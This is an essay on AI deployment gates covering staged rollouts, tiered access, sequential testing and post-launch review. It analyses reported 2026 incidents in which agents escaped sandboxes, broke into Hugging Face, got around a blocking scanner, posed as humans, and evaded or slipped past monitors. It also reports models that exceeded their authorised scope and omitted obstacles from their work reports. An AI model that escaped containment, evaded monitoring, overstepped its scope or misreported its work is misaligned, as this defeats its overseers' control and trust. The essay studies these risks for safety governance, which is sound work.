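Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) think the company delivered much less. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects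 to deepen the arrangement. Such access matters for release decisions because employees may have doubts that never reach a formal report.

### Four possible outcomes

A reviewer who can only approve or reject a launch will feel pressure to approve one that is mostly fine. Four outcomes give more room:

| Outcome | What it could mean for the invented assistant | A real case |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | All adults get the browser | ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched worldwide in August 2026 |
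| Approve for fewer people or with fewer powers | The browser can read pages but can't submit forms | GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI first gave to selected security customers |
| Hold | Teenagers wait while the company retrains its classifier | GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided not to release |
| Withdraw | The company disconnects the email accounts | The long-running model whose internal use OpenAI paused in July 2026 |

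When the company grants a limited approval, it has to write the limits into the gate condition, so that a later update letting the browser submit forms triggers another gate review. A hold needs a written condition for ending it, because otherwise it will probably end only when someone gets impatient.

In *Operational AI Deployment Assurance*, Alsayed (2026) argues that many organisations report a problem without specifying what should happen to the system. He proposes linking test results to states such as deployable, restricted or under reassessment. His evaluation concerns fairness in facial recognition, so it provides little evidence about chatbots or agents, but his criticism applies to them too.

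### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's scheme of November 2026, with its safety reviews before internal and external deployment, combines four kinds of protection: sandboxing, alignment (training the model to act as people intend), safeguards that block harmful actions, and monitoring. Their relative importance changes with the model's access:

| | Research | Internal deployment | External deployment |
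|---|---|---|---|
| What the model can reach | No live internet during frontier training | Possibly the internet, Slack, code and internal systems | Whatever customers connect to it |
| Sandboxing | Carries much of the weight | Carries less, because the work requires access | Carries less |
| Alignment | Too uncertain to rely on fully | More important, with a test the model must pass first | More important |
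| Blocking safeguards | Cut the research cluster off from the internet | Aim to stop leaks and attempts to get round restrictions | Also stop customers from misusing the model |
| Monitoring | Carries much of the weight | Covers all uses with tools | For GPT-6 Astra, covers all uses with tools |

During research, OpenAI assumes that it can't yet rely on the model's good intentions. It therefore isolates the model with restricted sandboxes, virtual machines and network barriers, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Employees can't do much practical work with a model isolated this way. Once a model enters internal use, according to OpenAI, employees can give it access to the wider internet, Slack and the company's code, so the company depends more on alignment, blocking safeguards and real-time monitoring.

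The review before internal deployment matters as much as the one before a public launch. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* notes that the public had no access to the models behind OpenAI's two incidents of July 2026. It also warns that employees may work with versions that have no refusal training, and that a model could quietly sabotage the research behind its successors. A company would miss both risks if it treated its own staff as a safe first group.

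However, as access grows, OpenAI relies less on isolation and more on alignment and monitoring, and its newer models are harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. Astra sometimes evaded the company's monitors when testers instructed it to. OpenAI stresses that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. That is reassuring about ordinary behaviour, but weaker monitoring leaves less protection if the alignment results turn out to be wrong.

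The reviews are also loosely defined. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's decisions about each stage, which leaves open who decides when it doesn't.

### One model with several levels of access

Tiered access gives different groups different capabilities or safeguards on the same or closely related models. OpenAI used it for GPT-6 Astra, which could help people both defend and attack computer systems.

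Astra went first to organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for cybersecurity work, with paying ChatGPT customers and developers to follow "in the coming days", as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported. The customers' version refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, it can review code for security flaws but won't create exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. By November, OpenAI had at least four levels of access:

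| Group | What the group gets |
|---|---|
| Accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk | Astra with more refusals and closer monitoring |
| Paying customers and developers | Astra for general work and basic defensive security |
| Daybreak Blue | Astra for advanced defensive security, after a trial with a small group of testers |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-6 Cyber for authorised attacks on systems, such as penetration tests |

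OpenAI approved Astra's release partly because of tests of its safeguards. In a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests, while Sol refused 59%. OpenAI adds classifiers to catch requests the model fails to refuse, like the other 8.5% in Astra's test. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking exercises in which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. Sol tried to cheat in 56% of these tests and Astra in none.

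Test results depend on the access tier as well as the model. OpenAI measured Astra's ability to write exploits with Daybreak Blue access, so those scores overstate what an ordinary customer can get. Judging the Daybreak version by the public version's results would be more dangerous than the reverse, because the public version's refusal rates are no evidence that the Daybreak version is safe.

A company might accept the risk of a more permissive tier because the model can help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers find them. CNA reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, and that it helped them develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel. OpenAI gave the model to selected Daybreak Red customers, planned to include the rest over the following weeks, and opened the older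 GPT-5.6 Cyber to the whole group at once. This is a sensible approach because every customer gets a useful model while only a few try the riskier one.

Later that month, OpenAI tightened access to the permissive settings of GPT-6.2 Astra. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company's plan to reduce cybersecurity refusals only for customers separately approved for Daybreak Red. Approval covers a particular field and use, and monitoring continues.

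Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Attacks on Anthropic's browser extension succeeded slightly more often with Fable 5 than with Mythos 5. A difference this small may be due to chance, but a company can't assume that a result for one version holds for the other.

A company can limit a launch for reasons other than safety. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra's limited start would also give the company time to add computing capacity, because the model is very large. Outsiders therefore can't tell from a staged release how much of the caution is about safety.

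### What vetting can and cannot establish

Vetting can establish that a customer is a real organisation, that a named person works there and that their stated purpose is plausible, and it may confirm that they have permission to test a particular system. It can't establish what that person will do next month, whether a colleague will borrow the account, or where the results will go outside the product.

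If somebody steals or shares an account, the vetting evidence describes the wrong person. The risk grows with the size of the tier even if every applicant is honest. Suppose each vetted account has a 0.1% chance of being stolen in a given month, independently of the others. With 500 accounts, there is a 39% chance that at least one will be stolen that month, and with 5,000 accounts the chance is over 99%. A company that expands a vetted tier tenfold should therefore plan for stolen accounts, however good its background checks are.

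The company can make a stolen account less useful. It can tie the account to a physical security key, require a fresh login before the riskiest tasks, and limit a penetration tester to the systems named in their contract. It can also watch for sudden changes in use. If a hospital's security team has spent months checking its own servers and its account is suddenly used to attack a power company, the company that runs the AI system should suspend the account before investigating.

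The same problem could arise in a more ordinary way with the invented assistant. A father passes the age check and connects his email, and then his fourteen-year-old daughter uses the assistant on the family laptop. The check was correct, but she now has access to his inbox under adult safeguards. The company could let families create separate profiles and apply teenage safeguards when a conversation seems to come from a child, but neither measure will catch every case. The company should assume that some teenagers will get the tools on the same day as adults.

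### A staged rollout for the invented assistant

The company should introduce the two changes to separate groups, so teenagers get the text-only assistant while adults try the tools. It also sets the rules for each step before the first one starts:

| Step | Who gets what | Length | Pause if | Going back | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers 1 | 10,000 teenagers, text only | 4 weeks | One serious failure | Close the pilot and point users to other help | Head of safety |
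| Teenagers 2 | 100,000 teenagers, text only | 5 to 10 weeks | Three serious failures in a week | Return to the first group | Head of safety and an outside clinician |
| Teenagers 3 | All teenagers, text only | No fixed end | 16 serious failures in a week | Return to 100,000 | Chief executive, if the head of safety agrees |
| Tools 1 | 200 employees; the assistant reads pages and drafts emails | 4 weeks | Any email or form it sends by itself | Disconnect the tools | Head of security |
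| Tools 2 | 5,000 adults; the user approves each email | 8 weeks | One harmful leak | Drafts only | Heads of safety and security |
| Tools 3 | 50,000 adults; it sends emails alone, to five people at most | 8 weeks | Two harmful leaks in a week | User approves each email | Chief executive, if both heads agree |
| Both | 10,000 teenagers with the browser but no email | 8 weeks | One serious failure | Remove the browser | Chief executive, if both heads agree |

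The last step starts only after the other two have succeeded, and it needs its own tests first. If the company gets that far, it can use the same procedure to open the tools to all adults.

The pause rules depend on the size of the group. The first 10,000 teenagers should have about 80 high-risk conversations in four weeks. Over that period, an assistant that fails 0.4% of the time, the company's threshold, has a 27% chance of at least one failure, and one that fails 0.1% of the time has an 8% chance. Pausing after one failure will therefore cause few unnecessary interruptions if the assistant is good.

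With 100,000 teenagers, a single failure is much less surprising. Pausing after three failures in a week still catches a bad assistant quickly, since one that fails 2% of the time would trigger a pause in about three weeks out of four. Once all million teenagers have access, the threshold allows eight failures a week, and an assistant at the threshold would reach 16 by chance in fewer than 1% of weeks. The company should still investigate each failure it finds, whether or not the rollout pauses.

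Launching to each group separately makes the cause of a failure easier to find. Suppose serious failures occur once per 100,000 conversations among adults without tools, once among adults with tools, and four times among teenagers without tools. If tools add no more risk for teenagers than for adults, teenagers with tools should also have about four. If they have 12, the combination is causing a problem that neither change caused alone. If the company had launched everything together, it would have seen only the 12 and could not have told whether the new users, the tools or the combination was responsible.

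People who volunteer early may be more careful or more skilled than those who come later, so the company should choose testers at random from a wide group. Anthropic, for example, could learn little about people who do sensitive work from its first browser pilot, because it prudently left them out.

Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, points out that restoring an old configuration can't reverse what an agent has already done in the outside world. For example, disconnecting an email account doesn't recall the messages the agent has sent. Removing access can also hurt people. A teenager who talks to the assistant every night shouldn't find it gone without warning, so the company needs a plan for withdrawing access before it admits such users.

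### Why a normal confidence interval permits only one look

A company that watches a rollout will want to check the results every week and expand as soon as they are good enough. An ordinary 95% confidence interval isn't reliable for this, because the 95% applies to a single look at a sample whose size was fixed in advance. If the company calculates such an interval ten times at evenly spaced points as the data accumulate, the chance that at least one of them misses the true rate is about 19%. A company that stops at the first favourable result will tend to stop when chance has made the results look better than they should.

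Lonkar names two established solutions. In a group-sequential design, the team plans a few checks of the data and divides the allowed chance of error among them. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals wide enough to stay valid however often someone checks the data.

A closely related method uses a running score, and the company can apply it to the 100,000 teenagers in the second step. The score starts at 1. After $c$ high-risk conversations without a failure and $x$ with one, it is:

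$$S = \left(\frac{0.999}{0.996}\right)^{c}\left(\frac{0.001}{0.004}\right)^{x}$$

The score compares how well two failure rates, 0.1% and 0.4%, explain the results. It starts at 1, rises by about 0.3% with each clean conversation, and falls to a quarter of its value with each failure. The company can expand once the score reaches 20. If the true failure rate is 0.4% or more, the score doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This limit holds whether the company checks the score once a month or after every conversation.

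The freedom to look at any time costs extra data:

| Failures so far | Conversations in a fixed test | Conversations in the sequential test | Weeks at 200 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 748 | 997 | 5.0 |
| One | 1,185 | 1,459 | 7.3 |
| Two | 1,572 | 1,920 | 9.6 |

The middle columns aren't equivalent, because the company must choose one of the fixed test's three rows in advance, while the sequential test allows all of them. An assistant that fails 0.1% of the time would pass the sequential test after about 1,850 conversations on average. One that fails 0.3% of the time meets the threshold but has only about a 22% chance of ever passing, because the company designed the score to recognise a rate of 0.1%, a figure it has to choose before seeing any data.

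The company must also keep the assistant unchanged during the test. Lonkar stresses that once a team uses a result to modify a system, that sample no longer counts as fresh evidence for the modified version. If the company rewrites the system prompt after the first failure, the score resets to 1.

Testing successive versions also raises the chance of a false pass. If five versions are exactly at the threshold and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 23%. Lonkar therefore divides the allowed error among successive versions. The company could require a score of 40 from its first version, 80 from the second and 160 from the third, which keeps the total chance of a false pass below 5%. Lonkar hasn't tried his framework on a real agent, though the statistical tools he combines are much older.

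The company can still pause early. Checking the results repeatedly is a problem when a lucky result could lead to an expansion. If an unlucky result leads to an unnecessary pause, the company loses some time but doesn't expose anyone to more risk.

The score counts only the failures the company finds, so reviewers need to keep reading a random sample of unflagged conversations throughout the rollout.

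### The pressure to pass

By the time a model reaches its release review, the company has already spent most of the money. Astra required OpenAI's largest training run "by far", Fortune reported, and customers were waiting. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that the staggered rollout frustrated so many users that Altman apologised and promised broader access soon. California has since sued OpenAI, and ITPro quotes the attorney general's claim that the company's culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". Whether or not that allegation is true, any company that sells the models it tests has an incentive to put growth and speed ahead of safety.

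Competition adds to the pressure, and three leading developers have written policies that take it into account.

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The reasoning is that strict limits on one product protect few people if anyone can get the same dangerous help elsewhere.

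Google DeepMind uses similar reasoning when it weighs what other public models already allow. Blocking a chemistry answer that several free models provide may inconvenience students without slowing an attacker.

Comparing each new release with the riskiest model already available invites risk creep, because the baseline moves. If each release is allowed to be 20% riskier than that model, the accepted risk can reach about 2.5 times the original after five releases by competing companies. A fixed baseline would avoid this, but then a company might have to keep restrictions that no longer protect anyone.

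A company can at least test whether its rival's behaviour makes a difference. Suppose a rival chatbot admits teenagers and fails in 2% of high-risk conversations, while the invented assistant fails in 0.8%, twice its threshold. Launching would reduce harm if all of the assistant's teenage users came from the rival, and would only add harm if none of them had used a chatbot before. Assuming equal use, the launch breaks even when 40% come from the rival and the rest are new to chatbots, because 0.8% is two-fifths of 2%. The company could ask teenagers in the pilot what they used before. Without that evidence, it would be guessing in favour of the launch if it assumed that teenagers would otherwise use something worse.

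Anthropic's February 2026 policy change affected development as well as release. Its earlier policy committed it to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under version 3.0, it no longer has to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argues that a careful developer that stops alone may leave the frontier to less careful ones. A unilateral pause could indeed make things worse. But a company is most tempted to skip a pause when its rivals are close, which is when the commitment no longer applies. If each leading company makes its caution depend on the others, all of them can continue while sincerely believing they have no choice.

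In late 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for common standards so that companies taking more precautions wouldn't fall behind, InfoCom reported. The limits in these standards could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows. Growing confidence is a better reason to relax a requirement than a rival's carelessness, because it depends on evidence that the safeguards work. But the proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits. It also relies partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI's chief scientist admits is hard to compare between laboratories.

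Until such standards exist, a company can reduce the pressure through its own procedures. It can set the pass marks before testing and keep the launch date out of the reviewers' targets. It can also make "hold" the default if nobody signs, so an executive who wants to go ahead has to sign the approval.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to the model it had launched less than a month earlier. The company confirmed that the update "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The model had problems with "staying within scope and authorization" and with how it told users about the work it had done (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

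OpenAI kept its requirement and withheld a finished model because of how it behaved, even though it was competing closely with Anthropic for business customers. The decision probably cost less than blocking a first release would have, because customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra. A company with no earlier version to sell would find the same choice much harder.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. In safety report passages quoted by thezvi, OpenAI says the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. A similar problem was one of the two reasons for holding back GPT-6.1. The new model may well have been better than GPT-6.1 in this respect, but the published comparison is with GPT-6, and OpenAI explained the earlier decision without giving a score or a pass mark. Outsiders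 therefore can't tell whether the model improved enough to meet the bar or OpenAI lowered it.

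## Keeping the gate up to date after launch

Once the rollout ends, nobody has to look at the invented company's gate again until the approval expires or someone plans another launch. In the meantime, people find new uses for the assistant, teenagers recommend it to their friends, websites change and attackers learn. (All figures about the company are still invented.)

### How a gate goes stale without an announced change

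Growth in one group can use up the whole risk budget. The company launched with a million adults, a million teenagers, a budget of ten serious failures a week and a target failure rate of about 0.27%. At that rate, the budget covers 3,750 high-risk conversations a week. Adults account for 500 of them, so the budget runs out when the number of teenagers reaches about 1.6 million. By then, the total number of users has grown by only 31%. Under its earlier rule, the company would reopen the gate only when the total doubled, which would be far too late, so the company has to count each group separately.

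People also give an agent longer and harder tasks as they come to trust it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the limit on computing power in a test changes agents' measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they can solve. If the company's testers stopped the assistant after 200 steps and customers let it run for 900, the old results probably understate what it can do and what can go wrong.

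An outside service can change the assistant's powers without the company's involvement. For example, the email provider might add file sharing under a permission the assistant already has, which would let the assistant give strangers access to documents. The drift trigger that Abraham and Bucknall propose might catch this if the company ran a fixed set of errands every week, but only if one of the errands involved files. A log of every kind of action the assistant attempts would be more reliable.

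Attack methods also improve after launch. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests, against the best-defended systems. Once such a technique is published, a chatbot's old jailbreak results may be too optimistic, even if the chatbot hasn't changed.

Most of these changes show up in data the company already has. A near miss (last row) is an event in which one safeguard failed but another safeguard, or luck, prevented harm.

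| Signal | What a change may mean | Level at which a review starts (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of users | One group is using up the risk budget | 1.3 million teenagers, or signs of a teenager in 5% of adult-version conversations |
| Run length | People hand over longer errands than the testers tried | More than 1% of errands outlast the longest test |
| Permission requests | A website or tool has changed, or users want something new | Any new kind of permission |
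| Flag rate, for each group | Prevalence has changed, or the classifier has got worse | A 5% change in either direction |
| Appeals | The age check or classifier is making more mistakes | The share of successful appeals doubles |
| Near misses | Attackers are getting closer, or one safeguard is carrying the others | Twice the number at approval, or the same near miss twice |

The flag rate reveals changes early because the company has so many flags to count. In a million teenage conversations, the classifier described earlier flags 11,780, and chance alone rarely moves that number by more than 3%, so a 10% rise is almost certainly real. If the classifier works as well as before, risky conversations have increased by two-thirds, because most of the original flags were mistakes and almost all the extra ones come from risky conversations. But the classifier may instead be flagging 1.12% of harmless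 conversations, up from 1%. The company needs a new labelled sample to find out which happened.

A fall in flags can be worse. If teenagers adopt new slang and the classifier's catch rate drops from 90% to 60%, it misses four times as many risky conversations, but flags fall by only 5%.

Appeals against an age check reveal only the adults it misclassified as teenagers, because teenagers misclassified as adults have no reason to complain.

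If the levels are too sensitive, reviewers will stop taking them seriously. At least one of the six signals will give a false alarm in about 26% of months, or roughly three months a year, if each independently has a 5% chance of doing so in any month. The company also has to adjust for checking the signals every week, as it did with the sequential test during the rollout.

### Review dates, expiry and records

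Signals cover only the changes somebody thought to measure, so a gate also needs a date for its next review. Under the EU Code of Practice, OpenAI reconsiders the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with the exemptions described earlier. CDDO wants the most critical British public services to recertify their own models every quarter. Meta's settlement with US states requires an independent auditor to review its age checks every year. Google bases repeat capability tests on how much a new version has changed, while Anthropic's Risk Reports cover several models as they stand on one date.

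METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whole companies instead of single models. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, independent of public releases. Participating companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and information about how they used and monitored AI internally. A review like this can catch a risk that grows inside a company between launches.

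How often to review the gate depends on how quickly its assumptions go out of date. If the number of teenagers grows by 5% a month, the invented company reaches its limit after ten months, so a review every six months would come in time. At 10% a month, it reaches the limit after just over five months, before the first review.

Managers can ignore a review date for months, but an approval that expires forces the company to reduce access until somebody renews it. Cutting off a million teenagers because a manager missed a renewal would be cruel, so the consequences should depend on which approval has expired. When the approval for unsupervised email expires, the assistant could go back to writing drafts. The text-only version for teenagers could stop accepting new accounts but keep serving existing ones.

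*Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that effective regulation requires developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. A short review record can extend this practice past the launch. When the number of teenagers reaches 1.3 million, the invented company might write:

| Assumed at approval | Observed | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| A million teenagers | 1.3 million | Tightened the threshold from 0.4% to 0.32%, which the launch test still supports |
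| Errands of up to 200 steps | 3% run longer, and one ran for 900 steps | Stopped errands at 200 steps until longer tests are ready |
| The email permission covers only messages | It now covers shared files | Blocked file sharing until someone tests it |
| The classifier catches 90% of risky teenage conversations | 89% of 300 labelled examples | Nothing |

It is worth recording an assumption that held, because otherwise the next reviewer can't tell whether anyone checked it.

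### The assumptions that failed in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during an internal test of their hacking skills. OpenAI attributed the break-in to a combination of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, all set to refuse less for the test. The agents retrieved answers to the test from Hugging Face, according to The Indian Express. A gate that applied only to public releases could not have prevented this, because OpenAI's own researchers were using the agents.

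With refusals reduced, OpenAI depended heavily on containment and monitoring. It intended most of its agents to work in isolation from one another. According to its technical report, it had not enabled internet access or communication between agents in many training environments for the model that later drove the incident. The agents came to share a message board anyway, so the settings reflected OpenAI's intentions but not what the agents could actually do.

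OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal deployments and the training runs it considered riskiest, so it didn't cover every run with tools. Constantin reports that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

OpenAI chose what to monitor partly by estimating the models' abilities, which is circular because it ran the test to measure those abilities. A developer can avoid this problem by containing and monitoring each new model as if it were much more capable than the last one. The drawback is that the developer will take many precautions that turn out to be unnecessary.

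### What OpenAI paused and what it required before resuming

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), immediately after the incident the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of executing code, then decided separately about each workload.

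OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It put its largest planned training run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check the safeguards. OpenAI lifted that hold on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*.

The break-in was only one reason for these pauses. OpenAI had also found that Astra might meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Fortune (2026), which quotes this, adds that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety.

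Before work could resume, OpenAI set conditions that varied with the risk:

- Workloads that execute code written by a model need a stronger sandbox, as does software that a model's output could compromise.
- Riskier workloads need enough network barriers that one compromise doesn't open a route to the internet or to other internal networks.
- Monitoring must cover all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, and all use of Astra with tools.
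- The largest training run needed more evidence that the model was aligned.

OpenAI also reduced standing permissions and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. Work on Astra and cybersecurity had to meet the strictest standard, and a significant number of these workloads were still waiting in mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first, which was sensible because stopping that research also delays the evidence that could end the pause.

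The new monitoring starts with classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

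OpenAI says monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitors, though this varies a lot between workloads. Inference means running a model rather than training it. The increase is smaller as a share of all the company's computing. In an invented example where monitored inference makes up 40% of a company's computing, monitoring would add 8% to the total. That is still expensive, so a developer has a financial reason to monitor only the runs it considers riskiest, as OpenAI did before July.

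### Why the replay test is weak evidence

OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity from July with the new monitoring switched on. According to Business Today, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Even if the team had taken its full 30 minutes to respond, it could have paused the agents about an hour after the escape.

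OpenAI needed to run this test, since a monitor that missed the July incident would have been hard to defend. But engineers who build a monitor after an incident know what it has to find. A recording also can't react to being interrupted. Live agents might try to get around an interruption, as OpenAI's long-running model did when a scanner blocked it. Another model might reveal less in its reasoning. Business Today gives no false-alarm rate for the replay, and a monitor that flagged every run would also have passed.

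The result would prove little even if the July incident were a random draw from all possible escapes. At 95% confidence, one catch out of one is consistent with a monitor that misses 19 escapes out of 20. To show that the monitor catches at least 90% of escapes, OpenAI would need 29 independent ones without a miss:

$$0.9^{29} \approx 0.047 < 0.05$$

People who didn't build the monitor should design those escapes. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes OpenAI as saying that it recently stress-tested its monitoring with METR. AISI also has a team that attacks the internal monitors of frontier AI companies. A developer could also withhold the details of some real incidents from its engineers until they finish a new monitor, then test the monitor by replaying those incidents.

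### A second escape in September

In September, an OpenAI model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. Business Today reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the access within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause other work with tools on its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

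This escape is better evidence that the monitoring works than the replay was, because the engineers hadn't studied it beforehand. But the containment did not work as intended. OpenAI had designed its new network controls so that one compromise would not be enough to reach the internet, but in this environment a configuration error was enough. If OpenAI had strengthened only its barriers after July, and not its monitoring, the model might have stayed online much longer before anyone noticed.

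The September result still doesn't give a catch rate, because nobody can count the escapes that went unnoticed.

18 minutes is fast enough only if the agent needs longer than that to do harm. In July, the agents took more than a day to get from their sandbox into Hugging Face, so a reviewer would have had plenty of time. The invented assistant can send an email in a second, and all five permitted recipients could have read it before a reviewer opened the alert. For the email account, the company needs a check before sending, or at least a delay during which somebody can cancel.

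### How the AI Security Institute reviewed its own tests

In August 2026, AISI disclosed its own incident, in which agents based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol acted against real people and organisations during routine cybersecurity tests. The Indian Express reported that one agent created fake online identities and posed as a human to get approval for malicious code. The UK's AI minister said that the attempts failed and that AISI stopped them quickly.

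AISI had made a different assumption from OpenAI's. It expected the agents to stay within their task, even with the internet access it had deliberately given them to match a real attacker's tools. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the agents went outside their task in a small number of runs.

AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity evaluations and committed to three changes before resuming them: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring while the tests run, and a reassessment of how it designs tests and their environments. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work. By 1 October, AISI had made these changes and could resume most of its evaluations, though it called this only the first phase.

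Tighter limits on internet access can make a test less realistic. An agent with fewer tools than an attacker would have may score lower, and a developer could then wrongly conclude that the model is below a capability threshold. Realistic copies of websites inside the test environment can reduce this problem, but they take a lot of work to build.

On 23 October, three weeks after announcing that most testing could resume, AISI published its investigation of why Mythos 5 had attempted an attack. Resuming before publishing an explanation seems reasonable if the new controls work regardless of the model's reasons. A longer pause would also have left new models without an independent test.

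AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that rapid progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially as risks now emerge earlier, during development. Reviews tied to public launches will come too late for those risks.

Another company's incident is also a good reason for a review. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that it had examined more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity evaluation runs and found three in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. It blamed misconfigured test environments and paused those evaluations. At that rate, a random sample of 5,000 runs would have had only about a 10% chance of including one of the three. The invented company could search its own logs in the same way whenever another developer reports a failure.

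### What outside assessors can add

Employees who run a gate may keep checking the assumptions they already know about. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how four research groups, invited in November 2026, will work with the company's internal models and systems. METR will look for failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed, and it sets its own priorities within the training run it examines.

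Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work examining how well OpenAI's evaluations detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task). If METR finds failures that OpenAI missed, Transluce's work may help explain why the tests didn't reveal them.

According to thezvi, Apollo Research will send six people for four months to assess four claims. These include that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind a model's attempt to subvert its developers, and that models haven't attempted such subversion during internal use. Apollo will also list the questions it couldn't assess. The process is much like an outside review of a safety case.

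The publication terms are better than some earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but Apollo can tell readers how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though such a model drove the July incident.

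OpenAI also controls much of the access. In many cases it approves each member of the research teams, and it can choose which employees they speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who has seen a near miss and thinks managers are ignoring it may not want to raise it if OpenAI will be involved.

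OpenAI points out that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments. It also has to protect unreleased models and personal data, so it can't reasonably give every assessor unlimited access. But it can restrict access to confidential material without choosing the assessors itself.

Outside reviewers would need more time as well as better access. After the Hugging Face incident, two METR researchers and one from another organisation had six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

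Commercial ties can also affect independence. Goodfire, the fourth assessor, will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

thezvi objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For a deployment gate, this is a serious omission, because good tests protect nobody if the people who approve launches disregard the results. A planned second assessment by Transluce, of about eight weeks in early 2027, would cover part of this by including information on how evaluation results affect release decisions.

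A government assessor doesn't necessarily have more power. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI can't legally compel companies to share their models, so it depends on their goodwill. An assessor in that position has to consider whether it will lose access to the next model if it writes a harsh report.

The invented company is too small to host four research groups, but it could hire an outside clinician to read a random sample of teenagers' conversations every month, with names removed. She should draw the sample herself and be free to publish the number of failures she finds. A few hours of this would check the company's own count better than a long visit in which the company picked the conversations.
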